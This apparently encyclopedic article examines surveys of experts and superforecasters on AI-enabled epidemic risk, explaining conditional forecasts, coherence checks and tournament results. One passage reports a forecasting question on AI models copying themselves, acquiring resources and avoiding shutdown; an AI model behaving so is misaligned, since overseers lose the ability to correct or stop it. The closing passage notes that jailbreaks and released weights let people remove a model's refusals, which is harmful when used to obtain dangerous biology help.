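# Forecasts of biological risk conditional on AI capability milestones

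## Conditional forecasts and how to check them

Since 2025, researchers have asked panels of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters how likely a large human-caused epidemic is, and how that probability would change if AI models reached a stated level of skill in biology. A human-caused epidemic begins with the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen, and the threshold for a large one in these surveys is about 100,000 deaths. The first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), covered 46 experts and 22 generalists (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. By April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had matched such a team. On the face of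 it, the experts' estimate should now be about five times as high, and if it is not, something in the forecasts or in later events must explain why.

The 0.3% is a baseline forecast, the probability a forecaster gives for the outcome without assuming that any particular event has happened. The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, the probability of the outcome assuming that a stated event has happened. Here that event is a milestone, meaning that AI has reached a stated level of capability. Each figure is a median, the middle answer when a group's answers are sorted by size. The baseline already includes the futures where AI reaches the milestone, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks they are, so it is not the risk in a world where AI never reaches it. Most of the arithmetic below depends on this distinction.

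The panels include superforecasters as well as experts. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. According to *Partial Information Framework* (2015), the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into exclusive elite teams after the first year. Later researchers use the term a little more loosely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to seven people with the official designation and an eighth without it who had a comparable record. In the epidemic surveys, it means a generalist with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. It is unclear how far that record carries over to the forecasts discussed here, since McCaslin and colleagues describe low probabilities, long horizons and conditional questions as unusually hard to forecast.

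### What the two figures commit a forecaster to

Write E for the epidemic and M for the milestone. A forecaster's baseline has to be a weighted average of the risk with the milestone and the risk without it, and the weights are the chances that AI does or does not get there. This is the law of total probability:

P(E) = P(E | M) × P(M) + P(E | not M) × P(not M)

P(E | M) is the probability of E given M. For a single forecaster who holds both of the panel's figures, P(E) is 0.3% and P(E | M) is 1.5%.

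This forecaster's two estimates, a 0.3% risk of an epidemic overall and a 1.5% risk if AI reaches the milestone, are consistent only if the forecaster gives the milestone at most a 20% chance, which is 0.3 divided by 1.5. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the forecaster expects an epidemic in 30. If AI reaches the milestone in 1,000 of them, an epidemic strikes in 1.5% of those, or 15. That leaves 15 for the other 9,000, a risk of about 0.17%. If AI reaches the milestone in 2,000, all 30 epidemics fall among those and none are left for the rest. A chance above 20% would require more than 30 epidemics.

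| Chance of the milestone | Risk with the milestone | Risk without the milestone | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.29% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

Even 20% is a high estimate of the chance that AI would reach the milestone. A forecaster could give that figure only by believing that nobody could start such an epidemic, in a laboratory accident or on purpose, unless AI had first matched virologists on a test. Anyone who thinks the risk without the milestone is 0.2% or more must put the chance of the milestone below 8%. The panel's other answers are consistent with a low chance, since most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, and the conditional question assumed a result in the first quarter of 2026.

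The standard defence of such rules, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* and elsewhere, uses bets. A forecaster might give the epidemic a 0.3% chance overall and a 1.5% chance if the milestone is reached, and give the milestone a 40% chance. The last two figures imply a 0.6% chance that both happen. She should therefore be willing to pay $6 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if both happen, and to sell for $3 a ticket that pays $1,000 if the epidemic happens. These trades leave her $3 down, and if her ticket pays, she owes the same $1,000 on the one she sold, so she loses at least $3 whatever happens.

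The same limit applies to any rare outcome, because a forecaster with a small baseline must think a large increase in the estimate unlikely. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a forecaster who puts an event at one in a million can allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that would raise his estimate to 0.1%. Their measure of a question's worth, the value of information, accounts for this by weighting each possible answer by its probability. It is the average distance a forecaster expects the answer to move her forecast, as a share of the most that any answer could move it. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) By this measure the virology milestone was worth asking about, since it comes to about 7.5% of the maximum for the forecaster in the 10% row of the table. The best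 question in their own study averaged 6.3% among the eight superforecasters, though the outcome there was human extinction from AI by 2100.

### Why a panel's medians can break the rule

A group's median forecasts need not satisfy any of these constraints. Each of the three invented forecasters below is coherent, meaning that that forecaster's own figures obey the law of total probability.

| Forecaster | Chance of the milestone | Baseline | Risk with the milestone | Risk without the milestone | Own implied rise |
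|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 15-fold |
| B | 40% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.17% | 1.7-fold |
| C | 60% | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5-fold |
| Median | 40% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 1.7-fold |

The bottom row has the same headline figures as the 2025 panel, and they are incoherent because 40% of 1.5% is 0.6%, already twice the baseline. This happens because the median baseline is B's and the median conditional forecast is A's, and nobody on this panel holds both. The fivefold gap between the two medians also describes the members poorly, since two of the three would less than double their estimates and the third would raise hers fifteenfold. McCaslin and colleagues encountered a real case of this, and warn that a group's average relative update can give "a quite different story" from the figures calculated for each person.

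Median forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when they aren't conditional. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which criticizes a different way of combining forecasts, gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. The median for every event is 25%, so the three medians add up to 75% instead of 100%.

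Averages do better in that respect, but random error tends to pull them towards 50%, which matters a good deal at 0.3%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that this happens because there is far more room to err in one direction than in the other near the end of the scale. The median avoids this problem. If nine people answer 0.3% and a tenth answers 10%, the average is 1.27% and the median is still 0.3%. Spreads of this kind are normal in epidemic surveys. When Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Using the median is therefore defensible, but a fivefold gap between two medians is only a rough guide to how far a panel ought to move, and a strict test has to check each forecaster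 separately.

### What should happen when AI reaches the milestone

When an individual forecaster learns that the milestone has happened, her new estimate should equal her old conditional forecast. Philosophers call this conditionalization. *Conditionalization*, a chapter written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates it with the idea that what we conclude on learning something should reflect what we concluded earlier on supposing it. The implied update is the resulting change in the baseline, which for a forecaster with the panel's two figures is a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

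The rule applies only if "nothing else relevant is learned", as Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) put it in *Updating*. In practice, forecasters nearly always learn something else relevant. A forecaster who hears about o3's score may hear in the same months that AI companies have tightened their safeguards, or that a laboratory trial went badly for AI. In another of the 2025 survey's scenarios, with a different milestone, the median expert's risk estimate rose to 1.25%, then fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed two sets of safeguards, one on AI models and one on orders of synthetic DNA. A forecaster who learned of a milestone and strong new safeguards together could therefore stay near her baseline without being incoherent, though she could not if she learned only of the milestone.

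The exact wording of the condition also matters. The institute's memo describes the risk if certain results "were achieved in the first quarter of 2026", while the chart caption in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the risk if someone performed the evaluation in that quarter. AI matched the virologists by April 2025, most of a year earlier. Under the caption's wording, the early date hardly matters, because if one model passes a test in 2025, its successors will very probably pass it in 2026. Under the memo's wording, the forecasters were considering a later achievement than the real one. The early result suggests faster progress than the question assumed, which is, if anything, a reason to go above 1.5%.

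Sometimes nobody can be sure whether AI has reached a milestone. The institute called it only "likely" that AI had reached another one, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the risk if the milestone has been reached and the risk if it hasn't, weighted by the forecaster's new confidence in each possibility. With the virology figures, a 10% prior chance and a new confidence of 80% that the milestone has been reached, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 1.5% plus 0.2 × 0.17%, or about 1.2%.

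The survey asked about thirteen capability scenarios one at a time, so it leaves open how much the forecast risk should rise if AI reaches several of them. More than one scenario came with an increase of similar size, but these increases do not simply multiply. For example, two tests of virology knowledge largely measure the same thing, so a forecaster who has already raised her estimate because of one has less reason to raise it for the other. Forecasters need to be asked about both together to settle how far the estimate should rise. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters for the probability of an outcome given combinations of events, partly to find out how much independent information each event carried.

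### Milestones that cause risk and milestones that are signs of it

A conditional forecast does not claim that the condition causes the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues note that the link can be causal but need not be, and they did not ask their interviewees which it was. The virology test can be read in at least two ways. On the causal reading, a model that can troubleshoot experiments as well as a top team raises the risk by helping somebody carry out a release. Another reading treats the score as a sign of how fast AI is progressing in general. A forecaster who learns in 2025 that AI has matched virologists five years earlier than she expected will also expect much stronger models by 2028. She may raise her estimate because of those later models, even if she thinks the 2025 model is of little use to anyone with bad intentions.

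Both readings can produce the same 1.5%, and most forecasters probably hold some mixture of the two, but the readings have different implications for policy. Suppose a company trained its model to refuse virology questions, so that the public version scored badly. On the causal reading, the risk would fall as long as users could not get around the refusals. On the other reading, the low score would just be a worse measure of AI progress, and the forecaster should ignore it. Some conditions are clearly signs of risk rather than causes of it. For example, a controlled trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory does not cause epidemics, yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave higher risk estimates when asked to assume that a future trial had found a large benefit.

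How long an update should last depends on whether the milestone is a sign of risk or a cause of it. A sign becomes less informative as better evidence arrives. For example, a 2025 test score adds little once forecasters can observe the 2027 models directly. A cause continues to affect risk for as long as people who would misuse the capability have access to it.

### Three ways to check

Readers can check a pair of forecasts like 0.3% and 1.5% by asking whether the milestone happened, whether the estimate changed, and whether the epidemic occurred.

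The milestone is the easiest part of a conditional forecast to check. It needs a definition that leaves little room for dispute, and a score against named human experts comes close to that. The result tests the forecaster's view of AI progress. A panel can be badly wrong about when a milestone will be reached and still be right about what would follow from it. If the milestone is never reached, the conditional forecast remains untested.

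To see whether the estimate moved, researchers have to ask again, ideally putting the same question to the same people. McCaslin and colleagues listed this as a next step, for when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Parry and colleagues have already done it in the epidemic surveys, going back to their 77 forecasters after three months and getting answers from 65. Even a loss of that size can change a median. A footnote to their results attributes the difference between starting figures of 0.2% and 0.3% to which of the two groups was counted.

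Comparing the new answer with the implied update tests only whether the forecaster is consistent. She may move to exactly 1.5%, as her earlier answers implied, and still be far from the truth. Some experiments also suggest that people's updates will differ from the ones their conditional forecasts imply. Zhao and colleagues asked Princeton undergraduates how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a given swing state in the 1992 election. Students with no further information gave 51% on average. Students told to suppose that he had won, or lost, another state gave 53%, and students who watched the experimenter look up that other result gave 64%. In two further experiments with decks of cards, the average answers of those who supposed and those who learned did not differ, although the students who learned were closer to the true frequencies. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent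 Belief Updating*, ran an online experiment with bags of coloured balls. People who had to imagine the colour of a drawn ball underreacted to it more than people who saw it, and their answers were more than 50% further from the correct ones.

If experts behave in the same way, their conditional forecasts understate how far they will move, and a panel should end up above its implied update. The experiments may be weak evidence about biosecurity specialists giving forecasts of 0.3%, since the participants were students and online volunteers working mostly with probabilities in the middle of the scale. They do show that a mismatch between the two answers need not mean that the forecaster has learned something else.

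Forecasts would ideally be checked against whether a human-caused epidemic occurs, but when the yearly risk is near 1%, one year's outcome usually provides little evidence. A forecaster who puts the risk for 2028 at 0.3% gives a 99.7% chance of no such epidemic that year, and one who puts it at 1.5% gives a 98.5% chance. Someone who considered the two forecasts equally likely at the start of the year would still give the higher one a 49.7% chance of being right after a year without an epidemic. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 130 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by five to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by the same ratio, provided that investigators could agree that people had caused it.

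Researchers therefore rely on questions that resolve sooner. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on twelve questions about a laboratory trial, then looked separately at the epidemic estimates of the fifteen who scored best. This is a reasonable substitute if skill at predicting a trial carries over to predicting epidemics, but there have been too few epidemics to test whether it does.

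## Estimates of engineered-pandemic risk before AI milestones were asked about, 2022–2024

From June to October 2022, the institute behind the 2025 survey asked experts and superforecasters related questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease. Its estimates of pandemic risk are all baseline forecasts.

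### Who took part and what they forecast

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organizations that study existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It counted only 14 of the 80 as biorisk experts, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they are unlikely to represent the field, because the institute wanted some experts with an interest in existential risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where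 concern about existential risk is common.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster team later merged with an expert team, and finally everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments. They could revise their answers at every stage. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts, persuasive arguments and correct predictions of what other participants would say, and people typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

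The organizers kept the most severe disease scenarios out of the main tournament's discussions. Participants there debated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Separate surveys before and after the tournament asked about catastrophe (at least 10% of people dying within five years) and extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Participants answered those surveys without giving reasons, because the organizers feared that written arguments would create information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. As a result, nobody can check the reasoning behind the extinction figures, where the two groups disagreed most.

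| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Other pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

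Clancy converted the answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into yearly rates. The experts' answers imply that the risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity is 0.18% a year up to 2030 and 0.35% a year from then until 2050. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.04% and 0.06%. Both groups apparently expected the risk to grow, though Clancy calls this weak evidence because the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

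The experts' 0.18% and the 2025 panel's 0.3% are close but do not form a trend, because they are estimates for very different events. The earlier figure is for the deaths of 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, which is some 800 times the later threshold of 100,000 deaths. Smaller epidemics should be much more likely than ones that large, so the experts of 2022 were probably much more worried than the experts of 2025.

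The tournament also asked how many biological weapons attacks would each kill at least 100,000 people by 2050. The median superforecaster expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups, or about 0.7% a year in total. The median biorisk expert expected none from either. This is hard to reconcile with the median expert's 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the same date. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. Accidental laboratory escapes could also explain some of the difference. Another possibility is that some experts gave the most likely number of attacks, which is zero if an attack has less than an even chance of happening.

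### Arguments for high and low estimates

Williams takes the arguments from the teams' joint write-ups, so they can be sorted by high and low forecasts but not by experts and superforecasters. For natural pathogens, most teams started from the historical record, usually estimating a 0.1–0.5% yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Several noted that the most common estimates would imply a 20–24% risk by 2100. Most forecasters went well below that because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that this can now happen on a large scale only if a new human pathogen emerges. Forecasters cited faster travel, ageing populations and changes in land use as reasons for higher estimates.

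Past events are less useful for estimating the risk from engineered pathogens. Most forecasters counted only attacks that had caused the harm in question, so they started from a rate of zero on most of the weapons questions. Others wanted to include failed or suspected attempts. Forecasters with low estimates argued that biological weapons are costly, difficult to develop and impossible to aim, and asked why a government or terrorist group would choose them over bombs. Those with higher estimates replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, and that a few groups might want mass death for its own sake.

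Most teams agreed that technology would let more people make dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought defence would be harder than attack. They disagreed about how difficult it would be to make a pathogen lethal and transmissible enough, and about whether anyone who had one would succeed in using it. A forecaster who thinks a shortage of skill prevents attacks has much more reason to worry about an AI model that can supply the skill than one who thinks few people want to carry out an attack.

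### How far forecasters disagreed, and how little they moved

Forecasts varied widely within each group. For an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, Clancy found that the experts' median of 10.25% was at about the 90th percentile of the superforecasters' estimates. About a tenth of superforecasters gave a figure of about zero. The superforecasters' median of 4% was between the 14th and 21st percentiles of the experts' estimates, so only two or three of the 14 experts gave a lower figure. At least two experts gave more than 25%.

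Clancy also built a pessimistic forecast to resemble the views of the most worried experts, with a 5% chance by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. The implied yearly risk is highest before 2030, at about 0.75%. He took people with such views to believe that the dangerous period had already begun, before AI had shown much skill in biology.

To weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics, Clancy estimated how much yearly mortality would rise once advances in biology made such pandemics easier to cause. The increase was equivalent to one extra Covid-19 every 48 years based on the superforecasters' answers, and one every two and a half years based on the experts' answers.

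Four months of discussion did little to close these gaps. Between the two surveys, superforecasters cut their estimates of extinction from both natural and engineered pathogens about tenfold. Experts made a similar cut for natural pathogens, but their estimate for engineered pathogens rose slightly. Estimates of catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. Only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts remained by the second survey. Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both times, so dropouts do not explain it. But the hundredfold gap over extinction depends on the experts' median, which with seven answers is a single person's answer.

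Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views over the tournament. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their existing beliefs because forecasts for the distant future carried little risk of embarrassment. Several participants who commented on the institute's announcement also blamed the format. One recalled that feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

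Participants who gave higher estimates of risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Part of each person's biorisk estimate may therefore reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which evidence about biology would not change much. The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds, such as one in a million, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks or about probability, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate several times over.

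### How accurate the forecasters were by 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions, all of which had resolved by the middle of that year. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

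| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts in this table were specialists forecasting in their own field, so their results don't measure how well the biorisk experts foresaw progress in AI. Specialists were also not better at forecasting technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.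 The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting rapid change, which happened to be right for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not outperform extending the trend.

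The review gives little help in choosing between the 4% and the 10.25%. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Clancy, writing before the review, leaned towards the superforecasters, but their tournament record gives no clear reason to favour them. They did worse than the specialists on AI progress, the subject that matters most for the later surveys.

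### What an AI result should have changed

The tournament's answers do not include forecasters' views on how AI progress would affect the risk of an engineered pandemic, so they cannot show that forecasters who underestimated AI also underestimated that risk. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 10% chance to the AI results that actually occurred, close to her group's average, and a 0.25% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030, which was her group's median. By the law of total probability, her estimate of the pandemic risk given those AI results could have been anything from zero to 2.5%. Her recorded answers would be the same whether she thought strong AI would help defenders, make no difference or multiply the danger tenfold.

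Clancy faced the same gap when he estimated what forecasters believed about pandemics in a world that AI had not transformed. He used their answers on whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a year as a hint of how much transformation they expected, and raised their pandemic estimates to compensate. The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on his interpretation of the forecasters' reasons. Williams identifies the underlying problem as a limitation of the tournament and proposes asking for risk estimates conditional on different policies. She also suggests more short-term questions, including some about AI's progress in understanding biology.

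The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in a later project on why people disagree about AI. Its 22 participants were a "concerned" group of experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For each question, they forecast the answer and said how much a yes or a no would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

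*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* is an interview by Luisa Rodriguez in which the institute's research director discusses the results. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the two groups understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged. The answer to the best short-term question would be expected to narrow their initial gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

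One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, but their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. In the winter of 2024–2025, the institute asked biosecurity experts similar questions.

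## The first expert panel on AI milestones and epidemic risk, winter 2024–2025

The new survey asked the questions about AI that the 2022 tournament had left out. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2025 and calls the survey the largest study so far of expert views on how LLMs might help people use biological weapons. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters each gave a baseline forecast for 2028, then forecasts conditional on a series of AI milestones. According to TIME, the institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025. At that time, nobody had published the test results for o3.

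### Who took part

The institute recruited its experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a research network for people who engineer living organisms), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. It invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

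Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology (hands-on laboratory work with cells, DNA and viruses). Eleven reported expertise only in biosecurity and eight only in wet-lab biology. About 36 had a doctorate. The most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). This panel is much stronger on biological questions than the 14 biorisk experts of 2022.

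The panel's knowledge of AI is harder to judge. Estimating the risk from AI-assisted epidemics requires some idea of how difficult laboratory work is, who might want to start an epidemic, and what AI models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people who knew about laboratory work and potential attackers, but its breakdown of expertise has no category for AI. The workshop attendees had probably followed AI, but a professor of molecular biology might have had little reason to. This may partly explain why most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030.

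Recruiting at workshops on AI and biosecurity could also have raised the estimates, since people often attend such events because they already worry about the danger. Williams made a similar criticism of the 2022 experts. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts recruited from each source, so readers can't tell from it whether there were enough workshop attendees to affect the median.

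### The outcome and the milestones

The outcome includes accidents, so a forecaster's baseline covers leaks from professional laboratories in which AI played no part, as well as attacks by governments with their own scientists. A milestone that makes beginners more capable might have little effect on either risk, which would limit how much it should raise the total.

The threshold treats an epidemic with 150,000 deaths and one with 50 million as the same event, so a forecaster who thought AI would make epidemics much deadlier but only slightly more frequent had almost no way to express that view. Because each epidemic counted kills at least 100,000 people, a rise in the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would take expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. Parry and colleagues later used a slightly broader definition, which counted an outbreak if it caused either 100,000 deaths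 or $1 trillion in damage, so a small difference between the two surveys' baselines would not show that opinions had changed.

For each of the thirteen capability scenarios, the institute told participants to assume a result from the first quarter of 2026. Using one date makes the answers easier to compare and prevents forecasters from giving a low answer simply because they expect the result to come too late to affect 2028. At least 21 months would pass between the result and the start of 2028, enough time for people to learn to use the model and for companies to release better ones. But most of the experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so they had to imagine them arriving about four or more years earlier than they expected.

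The institute charted six of the scenarios in its summary and described four AI capabilities in words:

- AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test, which is called the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).
- AI performs strongly on long written questions about creating biological threats.
- AI enables 10% of non-experts to make living influenza virus.
- AI enables 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus.

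The test scores are much easier to obtain than the influenza results. Anyone with the questions and access to a model can measure how well it answers them, but finding out whether beginners can make a virus would take a long, expensive laboratory experiment with people. The influenza scenarios are also much closer to what might cause an epidemic, because a model can give good written advice that a beginner cannot follow.

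The VCT milestone was demanding, since matching the best of five teams is harder than beating a typical virologist. TIME described the April 2025 results as showing that AI could outperform virologists with PhDs, which is a lower standard than the forecast's. According to the paper's abstract, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the comparison between AI and the human teams in response to the survey's findings. Participants therefore had to estimate the danger from an AI model as good as the top team before they could know what score that team would get.

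### What the median expert forecast

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 |

If these yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% under the baseline and 14% under the VCT figure. According to the abstract, the median was also 1.5% for several other capabilities, so the figure is not specific to the virology test.

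The influenza scenario has a slightly lower figure than the VCT scenario, which is strange. An AI model that could guide half of all non-experts through making a virus would almost certainly match virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. The influenza scenario is therefore a small part of the VCT scenario, and it should be the most dangerous part. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if AI matches the virologists, there is a 20% chance that it also helps half of non-experts make influenza. If she gives a 1.25% risk when it does and a 1.5% risk overall, she must give a risk of about 1.56% when it does not, which would mean she believes AI is more dangerous when it is less useful to beginners.

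Probably very few of the experts believed this. With 46 answers, the median is halfway between the 23rd and the 24th, so 1.25% would result if those two experts answered 1% and 1.5%. If one of them had given the other's answer, the median would have been 1% or 1.5%. The difference between the scenarios is therefore too small to show which one the experts feared more. If they had thought mainly about what each capability would allow a beginner to do, they would probably have given a much higher figure for success in the laboratory than for a test score. The similar figures suggest that many of them instead treated each milestone as a sign that AI had become good at biology in general.

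A fourfold increase is also modest for such an extreme scenario. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) roughly estimates that about 20% of people with doctorates in wet-lab biology could already make a virus in a laboratory, as could 1% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Righetti is one of the panel study's thirteen authors, but these estimates are his own. If the panel's non-experts resembled the people with bachelor's degrees, AI would multiply the number who have the necessary skill by fifty, and beginners would be more likely to be able to make a virus than trained biologists are now.

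Suppose the risk from beginners with the necessary laboratory skill rose in proportion to their number. For a fiftyfold increase in their number to raise the total risk only about fourfold, they could account for only about 6% of the baseline (6% × 50 + 94% ≈ 400%). The median expert would then have attributed nearly all of the baseline risk to governments, trained scientists and accidents. Alternatively, the experts may have expected the newly skilled beginners to be less dangerous than those who already had the skill, perhaps because the few people determined to cause an epidemic would already have learned it. Either way, the experts cannot have believed that a lack of laboratory skill was the only thing preventing attacks.

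### How much the experts disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's chart of the conditional forecasts shows each median with a bar, which the caption identifies as the median's 95% confidence interval. The interval indicates how much the median might have changed if the institute had recruited a different 46 people of the same kind, not how widely the 46 people's forecasts varied.

The confidence interval for a median can be much narrower than the spread of the answers. One standard method of calculating it makes no assumption about how the answers are distributed. With the 46 experts' answers in order of size, the interval runs from the 17th to the 30th, which leaves out 16 experts at each end. For the 22 superforecasters, it runs from the 7th to the 16th. If the experts in the middle broadly agreed, the interval would be narrow even if the other 32 gave answers that were hundreds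 of times apart.

Differences that large are plausible, because the middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues later collected on almost the same question spanned a two-hundredfold range. If the first panel was as divided as theirs, about a quarter of its experts put the baseline at one in 20,000 or below, and another quarter put it at one in 100 or above. The panel's fivefold increase would then imply very different levels of risk. It would raise a 1% baseline to a 5% yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, which most governments would treat as an emergency, but it would raise a baseline of one in 20,000 only to one in 4,000.

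The institute found that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. The two groups had differed much more in 2022, especially about extinction. The gap may have been smaller in 2025 because forecasting an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 2028 requires less speculation than forecasting human extinction by 2100. The 2025 experts were also less likely to have been selected for an interest in existential risk, which may have narrowed the gap too. The agreement is some evidence that the experts were not simply exaggerating the importance of their own field. It is weaker evidence that the figures are right, because generalists asked about virology probably rely on what virologists have written.

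The superforecasters also do not seem to have become more worried between the surveys. The median superforecaster's 2022 forecast for biological attacks of this size works out to more than twice the 2025 experts' baseline, even though the later question also counted accidents. But different people answered the two surveys, and the earlier question asked for a number of attacks by 2050, so the difference may come from the wording.

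### The forecasts with safeguards

The institute used the influenza scenarios to ask about safeguards. Participants assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, then said how their estimates would change if governments and companies had adopted particular measures.

One group of measures concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models. Developers would have to keep these models proprietary and not publish their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They would also have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The second measure depends on the first, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

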